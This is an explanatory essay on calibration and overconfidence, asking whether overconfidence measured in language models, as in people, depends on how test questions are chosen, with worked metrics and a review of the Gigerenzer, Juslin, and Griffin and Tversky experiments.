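# Is Measured Overconfidence in Language Models an Artifact of Question Selection?

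## What overconfidence is and what it would mean for it to be an artifact

Overconfidence is the amount by which a judge's stated confidence exceeds how often the judge is right. Psychologists have measured it in people since the 1970s, mostly with quizzes. Participants answer general-knowledge questions and give the probability that each answer is correct. The experimenter then compares the average probability with the share of correct answers. Researchers now give the same kind of test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models are usually overconfident too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79% across eleven models.

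Researchers have disputed for decades what such a gap means in people. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, measured a gap of 13.8 percentage points on an ordinary quiz and −0.9 points on questions drawn at random from a domain their participants knew. They argued that much of the overconfidence in the literature was an artifact, meaning a result that comes from the method of testing and not from the person being tested. Asking whether the same holds for language models requires a careful definition of overconfidence, because the term refers to several quantities that can give conflicting results.

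### Stated confidence, and what it leaves out

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a person or model reports in words or numbers. Papers on language models often call it verbalised confidence. A prompt is enough to obtain it from a model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds to each four-option question a request for a letter and a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty and 25 means a pure guess. Michael and colleagues instead request a probability for every option and use the one for the option the model ranks highest.

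Researchers can also measure a model's confidence in a way they can't with a person, by reading the probabilities it computes for each possible next piece of text. They can compare the probability of "A" with those of "B", "C" and "D" without asking the model how confident it is. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this implicit confidence and distinguish it from explicit confidence, since the two often differ. The comparison with human quizzes concerns explicit confidence.

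Explicit overconfidence takes more than one form, and *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts the research on people into three. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five questions out of ten right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people. The paper measures it as a person's expected lead over someone else minus her actual lead, so a student who expects 7 for herself and 5 for a classmate, when both score 6, has overplaced herself by 2 points. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, and it usually shows up as ranges that are too narrow. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain quantities such as the length of the Nile, they are right less than half the time.

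Moore and Healy point out that hard tasks, which produce the most overestimation, also lead people to rank themselves too low compared with others. So a finding about rank is not evidence about confidence in answers, and the two may even be wrong in opposite directions.

Nearly all tests of language models collect a probability for each answer, and these probabilities mix overestimation with overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone overrates both her chance of scoring the point and her knowledge. Estimating the total score is a separate judgment. A person can say 80% after each of fifty questions and then guess that she got thirty right. If she did get thirty right, her single answers were overconfident by 20 percentage points, but her estimate of the total was perfect. The dispute about question selection concerns confidence in single answers.

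### Calibration, the overconfidence score, calibration error and discrimination

Suppose a judge answers twenty questions. On ten, the judge claims 90% confidence and gets eight right. On the other ten, the judge claims 60% confidence and gets four right.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. In symbols, a calibrated judge satisfies

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c, for every level c.

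*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains that if a model makes ten predictions at 70% confidence, seven should be correct, and a model that gets only four right is miscalibrated at that level. The judge with twenty questions should have had nine right in the first group and six in the second, but had fewer in both.

The overconfidence score reduces this to one signed number:

overconfidence score = mean stated confidence − proportion of correct answers.

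Here the score is 75% − 60%, or +15 percentage points. A negative score means underconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues write the same quantity as an average of the gaps at each confidence level, weighted by the number of answers at that level. The gaps here are 10 and 20 points and the groups are equal in size, so the average is again 15 points.

Machine-learning papers more often report calibration error, usually as the "expected calibration error" or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bands of confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, drops the sign, and averages:

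ECE = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |proportion correct − mean confidence|.

For the twenty questions, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. This matches the overconfidence score only because confidence exceeded accuracy in both groups. If the judge had got all ten of the 90% answers right and eight of the 60% ones, accuracy would be 90% and the overconfidence score would be −15 points, but the ECE would still be 0.15. With seven right in the first group and eight in the second, the score would be zero and the ECE 0.20. Readers therefore can't tell from the ECE alone whether a model was overconfident, which is why Michael and colleagues also report the signed score. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliable model answers are across differently worded prompts, also reports both.

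Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the predictions are divided into bands. Pavlovic calculates ECE for nine predictions and gets about 0.10 with five bands and about 0.18 with ten. The overconfidence score for these predictions is +5 points in both cases, because it doesn't use bands.

The Brier score, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer, also avoids bands. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a judge gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. For the twenty questions, it is 0.225. The score is of limited use here because it penalises poor calibration and poor discrimination together and doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

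Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge above has twelve right answers and eight wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 48 of them and the two tie in 40, so AUROC is (48 + 20) / 96, or 0.71.

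Good discrimination can occur with terrible calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. Conversely, Grimbly (2026) observes in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that a model with 30% confidence in every answer has almost no calibration error if it gets 30% right, yet its confidence is useless for telling which answers to trust.

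A model can be badly overconfident and still rank problems better than chance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, then tried to settle them. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. Its overconfidence score was therefore +51 points, and its ECE was the same size, 0.513, because the estimates were too high in every band. Its AUROC was nonetheless 0.714. These estimates were forecasts of success, not confidence in answers already given, but the measures are calculated the same way. The model had also chosen the problems itself, keeping only those it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, so the +51 describes its forecasts on that list.

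### A score describes a judge and a set together

Michael and colleagues write their measure as overconfidence(Q), where Q is the question set. The dependence on Q matters because every quantity above is an average over some set of questions, so changing the set can change the number even if the judge stays the same.

Suppose a judge always reports 80% confidence. The judge's overconfidence score is +20 points on a set where 60% of the answers are right, and −10 on an easier set where 90% are right. Mixing the two sets equally gives 75% accuracy and a score of +5. If two thirds of the questions come from the easier set, accuracy is 80%, and both the score and the calibration error are zero. The judge hasn't changed, and AUROC is 0.5 throughout because a constant confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

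At least one real model has come close to this. In a test by Michael and colleagues on predicting a person's age at death, the average stated confidence of Claude Haiku 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, was 79.8%. Its overconfidence rose almost one for one with question difficulty (a slope of 0.996), as happens when confidence barely changes.

Discrimination also depends on the questions, not only on the judge. Grimbly found that confidence read from the output probabilities of seven models had an AUROC of 0.82 on a full set of English questions and 0.54 on the hardest tenth of them. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), a study of medical question answering, reports AUROCs of 0.891, 0.781 and 0.506 on three question sets. Servajean and Servajean explain that some dependence is to be expected because a judge's ability at the task limits the information available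 for judging whether an answer is right. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology that compares the information a judge's confidence carries with the information the judge's answers show to be available. It corrects for much of this dependence, though they note that recent work disputes how completely.

The set of questions also depends on how researchers handle failed replies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would make models that refuse mostly on difficult questions look better. Michael and colleagues drop replies they can't parse and keep only questions that every model answered, which cut their set of law-school logic questions from 230 to 86. Both choices are defensible, but the second changes the set of questions.

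### Three hypotheses

If a score depends on both the judge and the question set, a positive score on one test has several possible explanations. Telling them apart requires a reference class, the defined population of questions to which the result is meant to apply. For example, the class might be all pairs of large German cities, with the question of which city has more inhabitants. A representative set is a random draw from that class. A selected set is one chosen in any other way, for instance by looking for questions that are difficult, surprising or instructive.

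Under the **trait hypothesis**, the judge is more confident than its accuracy warrants, so its overconfidence score is positive on any reasonable sample, whether random or selected, hard or easy. A reasonable sample excludes sets that the judge answers perfectly, because confidence can't exceed 100% and the score therefore can't be positive on them.

The artifact hypothesis is that the positive overconfidence score comes from how the tester picked the questions, and that it would vanish in a random sample from the reference class. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome lies farther north. Rome does, but almost everyone gets this wrong, which makes the question more likely to appear in a quiz than a comparison of Berlin with Rome. Their participants had to state at least 50% confidence on questions with two options. If one person in ten answers such a question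 correctly, even the lowest permitted confidence gives a score of +40.

Selection can make a calibrated judge look overconfident even without trick questions. Suppose the judge who always says 80% answers a reference class of 100 questions and gets 80 right, which is perfect calibration. A tester then discards half of the correctly answered questions as too easy. The judge got 40 of the remaining 60 right, or about 67%, so the overconfidence score is +13.

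**The insensitivity hypothesis.** Stated confidence moves too little with difficulty. This is a real property of the judge, but the sign of the score depends on the questions. A simple way to write it is

stated confidence = a + b × accuracy, with b between 0 and 1,

where accuracy is the share the judge gets right on questions of a given difficulty. A perfectly calibrated judge has a = 0 and b = 1, and the one who always says 80% has a = 80 and b = 0. A judge with a = 40 and b = 0.5 claims 70% where accuracy is 60% (a score of +10), 80% where it is 80% (zero), and 85% where it is 90% (−5). The result is the hard-easy effect, the pattern in which overconfidence is larger on harder tests and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Michael and colleagues interpret their models' results in these terms.

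A positive score on a hard, hand-picked test fits all three hypotheses, so more tests of that kind can't distinguish them. A score near zero on one random sample counts against the trait hypothesis but doesn't establish the artifact hypothesis, since an insensitive judge also scores zero when the sample happens to have the right difficulty. Comparing random samples from a hard domain and an easy one is more informative. Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded from their own theory that the hard-easy effect should be absent if the tester samples both domains representatively.

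| Question set | Trait | Artifact | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, hard domain | Positive | About zero | Positive |
| Random sample, easy domain | Positive | About zero | Negative |
| Easy domain, questions picked for being misleading | Positive | Positive | Higher than in the random sample |

The artifact column holds only for domains that the judge knows from experience, because the theory behind it assumes that people have learned how reliable their cues are. It is much less clear which domains are familiar to a language model. These problems can also occur together. A judge can be too confident on all kinds of questions and also adjust its confidence too little for difficulty, and a tester can then make it look even more overconfident by picking tricky questions.

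Recent papers lean different ways on whether overconfidence is a trait of the model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* calls it "task-dependent rather than a single global model property". *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports an internal circuit that inflates stated confidence and stays much the same across datasets within each model. That consistency suggests a trait, but the circuit responds largely without regard to whether the answer is correct, as the insensitivity hypothesis would also lead one to expect. A shared mechanism also doesn't show that the overconfidence score is positive on every dataset.

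## Random sampling of questions and human overconfidence

The artifact hypothesis needs an explanation for why people's confidence should match their accuracy on a random sample of questions but not on a quiz. Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed one, the theory of probabilistic mental models, which covers quick answers to two-option questions. According to the theory, people who don't know the answer rely on a clue, and their stated confidence is their sense of how often that clue is right.

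### How a cue becomes a level of confidence

Someone asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger first tries to answer from memory. If she recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000, she answers Bonn and is 100% sure. People can also answer by elimination, as when someone who knows that Polish cars carry the letters PL concludes that a car marked P comes from Portugal. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate that people settle only about 19% of quiz questions in these ways. Some of the answers people are certain of are still wrong, because memory is fallible.

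If memory fails, she has to infer the answer. She treats the two cities as members of a larger class she knows from experience, such as all cities in Germany, and looks for a cue, a fact that tends to go with size in that class. One such cue is whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top league of 18 teams. It helps only if she knows that one city has a team and the other doesn't. For each city, she may know that it has a team, know that it doesn't, or be unsure. That makes nine combinations, and she can use the cue in two of them.

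Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so she would have to try another cue. She might ask whether one of them is a state capital, whether one is in the industrial Ruhr and the other in rural Bavaria, whether one has a shorter number-plate code, or whether she has heard of only one of them. The theory assumes that people try cues in order of reliability and stop at the first one that distinguishes the options. All four of these cues fail for Heidelberg and Bonn, and she may end up relying on the fact that Bonn was then the capital of West Germany. When no cue works, she guesses and gives her confidence as 50%.

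The cue that decides the answer also sets the confidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues took all pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which one city had a Bundesliga team in the 1988/89 season and the other didn't. The city with the team was the larger one in 91% of the pairs. They call this figure the cue's ecological validity, and a person's own estimate of it the cue validity. Someone who has absorbed the pattern from experience will choose the city with the team and say that she is about 91% sure. In symbols, if city a has a team and city b has none,

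confidence in a = P(a is larger than b | a has a team, b has none; reference class).

### Why the overconfidence score should then be zero

Two premises lead from this account to a prediction about overconfidence. People must have learned the validities of their cues correctly, and the tester must have drawn the questions at random from the class in which they learned them. To see what each premise does, sort the questions on a test by the cue that a person used to answer them. The overconfidence score is then

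sum over cues of (share of questions answered with the cue) × [(learned validity − true validity) + (true validity − success rate on the test)].

The first difference is zero if people have learned the cue's success rate correctly, and the second is zero, apart from chance, if the questions are sampled randomly. For example, a cue that is right in 91% of the pairs in Germany should be right in about 91% of a random sample of them. Even then the match is approximate, because people use a weaker cue only on the pairs that stronger cues leave undecided, and its success rate on those pairs can differ from its rate in the whole class.

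Gigerenzer and colleagues call the premise about learning a bold assumption and support it with research suggesting that people register how often things happen almost automatically. They limit it to domains people know from their own lives and to group averages, since any one person may have learned the frequencies inaccurately. They also expect it to fail for people who have encountered an unrepresentative sample of the class.

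Quizzes violate the premise about sampling. In *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, Hertwig and Ortmann give the example of a quiz that asks which of two Australian cities is larger. The country's 20 largest cities form 190 pairs. Suppose a person's only cue is whether a city is the national capital. The cue separates the cities only in the 19 pairs that include Canberra, and it is right in 14 of them, or 74%. Now suppose the tester asks five questions, which pair Canberra with Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide. These are the five pairs in which the cue fails. A person who follows the cue and reports 75% confidence each time gets every question wrong and has an overconfidence score of +75 points, though she judged the cue's reliability almost perfectly.

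A tester can choose misleading questions without meaning to. Quiz writers look for somewhat difficult questions with interesting answers, and an answer is often interesting because it goes against what a good cue suggests. Gigerenzer and colleagues extend the argument to perception. They suggest that the items in a textbook chapter on visual illusions would probably produce the most extreme overconfidence of all, yet nobody would conclude from this that people generally misjudge what they see.

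### Brunswik's representative design

The demand for random questions was decades old by then. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued in the 1940s and 1950s that experimenters sampled people carefully so that they could generalise beyond their participants, but tested those participants on situations they had devised themselves and then generalised to the rest of life without similar justification.

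Brunswik called the remedy representative design. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) defines it as randomly sampling the things people judge in their environment, or constructing them so that they keep the environment's properties. The usual alternative is systematic design, in which an experimenter varies one or a few factors and holds the others constant.

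Hoffrage and Hertwig's *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* illustrates the difference with two studies of how people perceive size. In Brunswik's study, published in 1944, an experimenter accompanied a student through her daily life, stopped her at random intervals and had her estimate the size of whatever she was noticing, such as a second-floor window. In a vision laboratory in the 1980s, Hoffrage, then an undergraduate, put his chin on a rest and compared white squares that appeared one after the other in a dark box. The laboratory gives better control over causes, but Brunswik's study is better evidence of how accurately a person sees in ordinary life, because it keeps the natural relations between an object's size, distance, surroundings and visual cues.

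Brunswik's contemporaries mostly ignored or rejected the proposal, and he had no evidence that the way experimenters sample their materials changes their results. Later evidence on how people weigh cues is mixed. In one of the more rigorous comparisons that Hoffrage and Hertwig describe, livestock experts judged the breeding quality of pigs. They used nine to eleven cues for hypothetical pigs, whose features the experimenters had combined artificially, but fewer than three for pigs in photographs. Other researchers found no difference between the two kinds of material.

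Overconfidence was a promising case for Brunswik's argument because researchers had based a very general claim about people on haphazardly chosen questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no earlier study of confidence in knowledge that used a random sample of questions from a defined reference class.

### The first experiment

The researchers recruited 80 students at the University of Konstanz, most of whom had grown up in the surrounding state of Baden-Württemberg. The reference class was the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. For the representative set, they drew 25 of these cities at random and paired each with every other, which gave 300 questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Solingen or Heidelberg?" For the selected set, they took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first, and whether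 the zipper was invented before or after 1920.

Every student answered both sets, half of them starting with the representative set of city questions. After each answer they marked their confidence on a seven-step scale from 50% to 100%. On the selected set, average confidence was 66.7% and 52.9% of answers were correct, which gives the overconfidence score of +13.8 points. On the representative set, average confidence was 70.8% and 71.7% of answers were correct, which gives the score of −0.9. Most of the difference between the scores came from accuracy, which was 19 points higher on the representative set, while confidence was only 4 points higher. The theory predicts this, because picking misleading questions lowers a cue's success rate without affecting the confidence people have learned to place in it.

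The experiment also tested two standard ways to reduce overconfidence. The researchers warned half of the students that people usually overestimate their knowledge. They also promised half of the students a chance to win 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance. The warning did not change confidence. The prize raised it slightly, mainly among students who had not been warned. The average increase was 3.6 points in the confidence categories where the researchers found an effect. The choice of questions had a much larger effect than either the warning or the prize.

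On the city questions, the students were underconfident when they gave low probabilities and overconfident when they gave high ones, and the two errors cancelled out in the overall score of −0.9. Of the answers they called certain, 90.8% were right, compared with 72.4% on the selected set. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute wrong answers given with 100% confidence to faulty memory, which their theory allows for. The students' underconfidence at the low end of the scale is harder to explain. When they marked 50%, the level for pure guesses, they were right 56.3% of the time across the two sets, so some of these supposed guesses drew on real knowledge.

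### City questions matched for difficulty

The two sets differed in content as well as in how the researchers obtained them. The general-knowledge questions covered history, technology and many other subjects, while the city questions were only about the populations of German cities, so people may be better judges of their knowledge of cities. To check this, Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated the share of students who had answered each of the 50 general-knowledge questions correctly, then picked 50 of the 300 city questions to match those shares. Overconfidence reappeared on this matched set, and the calibration curve resembled the one for general knowledge.

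The result rules out content as the explanation, but matching questions on the errors people made also selects them. Suppose a person uses the football cue to decide 100 city pairs, says she is 91% confident each time, and gets 91 right. She is perfectly calibrated. To build a set on which half of the answers are wrong, a researcher can keep her nine wrong answers and add nine of the right ones. On these 18 pairs, the person's accuracy is 50% and her confidence is still 91%, so her overconfidence score is +41 points. The real effect was smaller because the students' cues and knowledge varied, but the matching worked in the same direction, favouring pairs in which a city was larger or smaller than its features suggested.

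Gigerenzer and colleagues take this as support for the theory, because they could produce overconfidence by choosing questions from a domain where it had been absent. Critics replied that the random city questions were just easier than the quiz questions. The matched set doesn't rule this out, because its questions were both selected and difficult.

### The second experiment

The researchers repeated the study with 97 new students and a new random draw of 21 cities, which made 210 pairs. This time they told the students, in writing and aloud, that the percentage of correct answers at each probability level should match that probability. They also tested whether the scale had affected the results. People can't use a scale that starts at 50% to show that they suspect they chose the wrong option, so about half of the students received one that started at 0%. This group rarely chose values below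 50%. Such values made up 0.6% of the answers, excluding one student who chose them 67 times.

Participants were again overconfident on the selected set, by 14.4 points with the full scale and 16.4 with the half scale. On the representative set, their overconfidence was 3.7 and 1.8 points, respectively.

| Experiment and question set | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
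| First, selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
| First, representative | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Second, selected | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 |
| Second, representative | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 |

Gigerenzer and colleagues write in their discussion that random sampling eliminated overconfidence in both experiments. Elsewhere they write that it "largely disappeared" in the second, which is closer to the data. The 3.7 points of overconfidence that remained in the full-scale group were three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to reflect only chance differences between students. On the representative set, 60 students were overconfident and 37 underconfident, while an unbiased group should have split about evenly. On the selected set, 92 were overconfident and 5 underconfident.

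The remaining gap could reflect a small real bias or which cities happened to be drawn. All 210 questions compared pairs from the same 21 cities, and each city appeared in 20 pairs, so one city much smaller than its reputation suggests could have lowered accuracy on many questions. Two draws aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that random sampling removed more than four fifths of the gap and that a bias of around 15 points isn't constant across tests.

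The pattern also counts against several older explanations. Psychologists had proposed that people look only for evidence that supports their chosen answer, or that they believe their answers because they want to be right. Either tendency should affect questions about Solingen and Heidelberg as much as questions about Buddha and Aristotle.

### Confidence in each answer and estimates of the total

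After every 50 questions in the first experiment, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the selected set, where they were overconfident in single answers, they underestimated the total by 1.2 questions on average. On the city questions, where their confidence in single answers matched their accuracy, they underestimated it by about 9 out of 50. One student guessed 28 for a block in which 40 answers were correct, and 71 of the 80 students guessed too low overall.

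The theory explains both results by assigning the two judgments to different reference classes. A student uses her knowledge of German cities to judge how sure she is that Solingen is larger than Heidelberg. She uses her experience of quizzes, including her past scores, to estimate how many of 50 answers she got right. Her estimate was about right for the general-knowledge questions because they were typical of quizzes, even though they were a biased sample of facts. The city questions were a fair sample of city pairs, but she underestimated her score on them because she expected as many misleading questions as in a typical quiz.

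Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine taster whose friend brings bottles from his cellar and has him guess their origin. The taster may have good grounds for being 80% confident in each guess. But he knows that his friend sometimes includes an untypical bottle, so he expects to get fewer than 80% right over an evening. If the friend starts choosing bottles at random without telling him, the taster's confidence in each guess will be accurate, but his estimate of how many he will get right over the evening will be too low.

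In interviews after the second experiment, students explained their own answers in a similar way. Of the 97 students, 67 had estimated that fewer than 100% of their "100% certain" answers were correct, although the instructions implied that the two figures should agree. Most of them said they had been completely sure of each answer but knew that some would turn out wrong, and couldn't tell which.

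The near-perfect estimates on the selected set are less impressive than they look. In the first experiment, the students thought they had about 25 out of 50 right on the quiz and about 27 on the cities, when the true averages were 26 and 36. Their estimates were almost the same for both sets, although their accuracy was 19 percentage points higher on the cities. This fits the idea that they carried over an expectation from earlier quizzes, but people who always guess "about half" would have done equally well on the quiz. In the second experiment, the estimates differed more between the sets. Students who judged blocks of 50 put their accuracy at 52.0% on the quiz and 63.5% on the cities, when it was 56.8% and 74.5%. An earlier study by the psychologist Ruth May found less accurate estimates even on selected material. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler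 and colleagues, 1996) reports that May's students had an average confidence of 81% in their answers about psychology and got 72% right, but estimated that they had got only 63% right.

Another possibility is that people use the two scales differently, so that they give a higher number when they state a probability than when they count, even if they feel equally sure. Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this by varying how many questions each of the students' estimates covered. If the scales were responsible, the gap between confidence and estimated accuracy should be the same for short and long series. Instead, it shrank from 18.9 points for series of 50 questions to 6.9 for series of two on the selected set, and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the cities. With only two answers to consider, students could remember how sure they had been of each and use that instead of their general experience of quizzes.

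Researchers dispute what follows from this difference. Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that many statisticians would not consider a gap between confidence in single answers and the long-run share of correct ones an error. If probability is defined as a long-run frequency, a probability for a single event has no meaning, so it can't be compared with a frequency. Brenner and colleagues replied that experimenters tell participants to use the scale so that 70% means right 70% of the time, and sometimes pay them accordingly. They added that a client whose lawyer is 99% sure of winning has reason to complain on learning that such cases succeed 75% of the time. Their reply is convincing about the use of confidence, since people who act on a stated probability need it to match a rate of success, however probability is defined.

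Brenner and colleagues also showed that asking about frequencies doesn't by itself remove overconfidence. They gave 39 Stanford students short personality profiles, for example extrovert, intuitive and decisive, and had them predict the answers to questions such as "Do you enjoy gambling?" Half predicted the answers of one person with the profile and stated their confidence. The others predicted what most people with the profile had answered and estimated the percentage. The two groups gave nearly the same numbers, and both were overconfident, with average confidence of 72.1% and accuracy of 59.6%. This doesn't contradict the Konstanz results, because asking about frequencies matters only when it changes the evidence people use. Both Stanford groups had the same profile to go on, whereas a student judging her overall performance on a quiz has evidence that doesn't enter into her confidence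 about a particular pair of cities.

Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude from the accurate totals that overestimation of knowledge is not "just an artifact of selected questions". If it were, the students should have overestimated their totals too. They keep the artifact hypothesis in a narrower form, in which selection inflates a judgment only when the questions are unrepresentative of the class that judgment draws on. The quiz was unrepresentative in this way for confidence in single answers.

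### Juslin's experiments

One research group's experiments with one kind of question would be a narrow basis for such a general claim. Peter Juslin, a psychologist at Uppsala University in Sweden, arrived at similar ideas at about the same time and tested them in work published in 1993 and 1994. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes the reasoning. People who write general-knowledge questions are drawn to surprising facts, so they unintentionally include too many items on which a sensible inference leads to the wrong answer. The title of Juslin's 1994 paper calls this "informal experimenter-guided selection of almanac items".

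To compare the two methods, a researcher first defines a natural set of objects, such as all the countries of the world, and then randomly draws the ones participants will judge. Juslin and colleagues expected confidence to be about the same on picked and random questions, and accuracy to be lower on the picked ones. The results matched these predictions. Participants showed the usual overconfidence on picked questions, but almost none on random questions, where between 70% and 80% of answers were correct. An even earlier study by Juslin, which Gigerenzer and colleagues learned of only after finishing their article, used random samples from several domains and also found overall overconfidence close to zero.

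These replications make it unlikely that the Konstanz result was peculiar to questions about German cities. They are weaker evidence for the details of the theory. Juslin and colleagues point out that a difference between picked and random questions doesn't prove that people record frequencies automatically. It also doesn't prove that people rely on a single cue, since anyone whose confidence is right on average in a domain, however they form it, will look overconfident on questions chosen to mislead them.

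### Which class to sample from

A random sample has to be drawn from a particular class, and Gigerenzer and colleagues drew theirs from cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants because 100,000 was a salient number. Hoffrage and Hertwig later found that the choice of limit affects how often a cue is right. By their figures, the football cue is right in 90% of the pairs it separates among the 65 cities above 100,000, 81% among the 31 above 200,000, and only 65% among the 16 above 300,000. Very large cities mostly share the features that distinguish cities from towns. Hoffrage, who co-wrote the 1991 study, writes with Hertwig that the team hadn't been aware of this when they designed it.

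Even a random sample can produce overconfidence if people's sense of how reliable a cue is comes from one class and the questions come from another. Hoffrage had Austrian students judge the populations of American cities. For one group he drew the cities at random from the 72 with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and for another from the 32 with more than 400,000. The first group was 70.7% confident and 72.3% correct, an overconfidence score of −1.6. The second was 73.6% confident and 61.5% correct, a score of +12.1, nearly as high as on the Konstanz quiz. Each group had only ten students, but results were similar in four further groups, for whom Hoffrage controlled how often students would recognise just one city in a pair. Their scores were −2.0 and +0.3 with the larger class, and +9.4 and +9.9 with the smaller one.

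The students in the second group recognised more of the names, which seems to have made them more confident. But recognition was a poorer guide to size among the biggest cities, where a recognised city was larger than an unrecognised one in 69.3% of pairs, compared with 77.4% in the larger class of cities. The students didn't lower their confidence to allow for this, and Hoffrage and Hertwig think it implausible that people could.

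Hoffrage and Hertwig therefore restate the condition for good calibration as a requirement that the questions be a random sample from the class in which people learned their cues. This makes the theory more accurate but harder to test. Whenever a random sample produces overconfidence, a defender can say that the researcher sampled the wrong class, and that reply cannot be tested unless the right class can be identified beforehand. Hoffrage and Hertwig admit that they have no general way to do this. They suggest using small, complete classes, such as all African states, or creating artificial worlds in which the experimenter controls everything that participants have seen. Other options are to count how often people come across different cities in newspapers and elsewhere, or to draw questions from participants' daily lives, as Brunswik did.

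## Whether difficulty explains the human result

The random samples that removed overconfidence were also easier than the quizzes. In the first Konstanz experiment, participants answered 72% of the random sample correctly, compared with 53% of the quiz. Griffin and Tversky objected in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that this difference could explain the whole result. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that the hard-easy effect turns from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 75% correct. By that pattern, a set with 72% correct should show hardly any overconfidence, however the researchers chose the questions.

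The Konstanz data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict overconfidence on a hard quiz and little on an easy random sample. The explanations differ on random samples from hard domains, where Gigerenzer and colleagues' cue theory predicts a score near zero and the difficulty explanation predicts a clearly positive one.

### Random samples from hard domains

Griffin and Tversky ran this test with American states. They drew pairs at random, such as Alabama and Colorado, and asked people which state had the larger population, the higher voting rate or the higher level of education. Juslin and colleagues report accuracy of 68% for population, 51% for voting and 49% for education. Brenner and colleagues report average confidence of 75% for population, so the overconfidence score there was +7 points. The score was significantly positive on all three topics and larger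 on the harder ones.

On voting and education, people did no better than chance, so a calibrated group would have reported 50% confidence on every question. According to the cue theory, they trusted cues that didn't predict the right answers. A defender of the theory can reply that it covers only domains people know from their own lives, and that few people ever compare states' voting rates. This reply is weaker for population, a topic very close to the German cities, but overconfidence on population was only about half as large as on the Konstanz quiz.

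*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992) summarises Griffin and Tversky's own explanation of why difficulty matters. Their explanation is that people attend to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and not enough to its weight, meaning how reliable it is. For example, they notice how warm a letter of recommendation is but don't sufficiently consider how credible its writer is. The theory predicts overconfidence when strong evidence has little weight, and underconfidence when weak evidence has a lot of weight.

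The researchers tested this in a game of chance, where strength was the proportion in a sample and weight was the sample's size. These can conflict. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 60% of the time. Four heads in five tosses make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads. Twelve heads in twenty make it 84% likely, although the proportion of heads is lower. Someone who goes mainly by the proportion will be more confident in the first case than in the second.

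Applied to quizzes, the theory offers a psychological explanation for the insensitivity described by the insensitivity hypothesis. On a hard topic, a person can have a vivid impression that one state is better educated than another without reliable grounds for it. Her confidence depends on that impression, so it falls less than her accuracy does as questions get harder.

Three topics are not many, but Brenner and colleagues could also draw on a summary by Juslin's own group of about 25 data sets, all with randomly sampled questions. Averaged across all the sets, confidence matched accuracy. But people were overconfident in all five sets where they got 65% or fewer right, by an average of 7 percentage points, and underconfident in all four sets where they got more than 78% right, by an average of 5 points. Across the sets, overconfidence rose with difficulty (correlation 0.78).

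Of the trait, artifact and insensitivity hypotheses, only the insensitivity hypothesis predicts both signs correctly. However, Brenner and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between accuracy and overconfidence can also arise for purely statistical reasons.

Brenner and colleagues concluded that difficulty is the major determinant of overconfidence, though not the only one. They knew of no evidence that random sampling reduces overconfidence beyond its effect on difficulty. Their own experiment doesn't test this, because they had picked the personality questions whose answers the students predicted. They quote a more relevant study, a 1995 conference paper by Ariely, Zauberman and Wallsten, as finding overconfidence on randomly selected knowledge questions after ruling out statistical artifacts.

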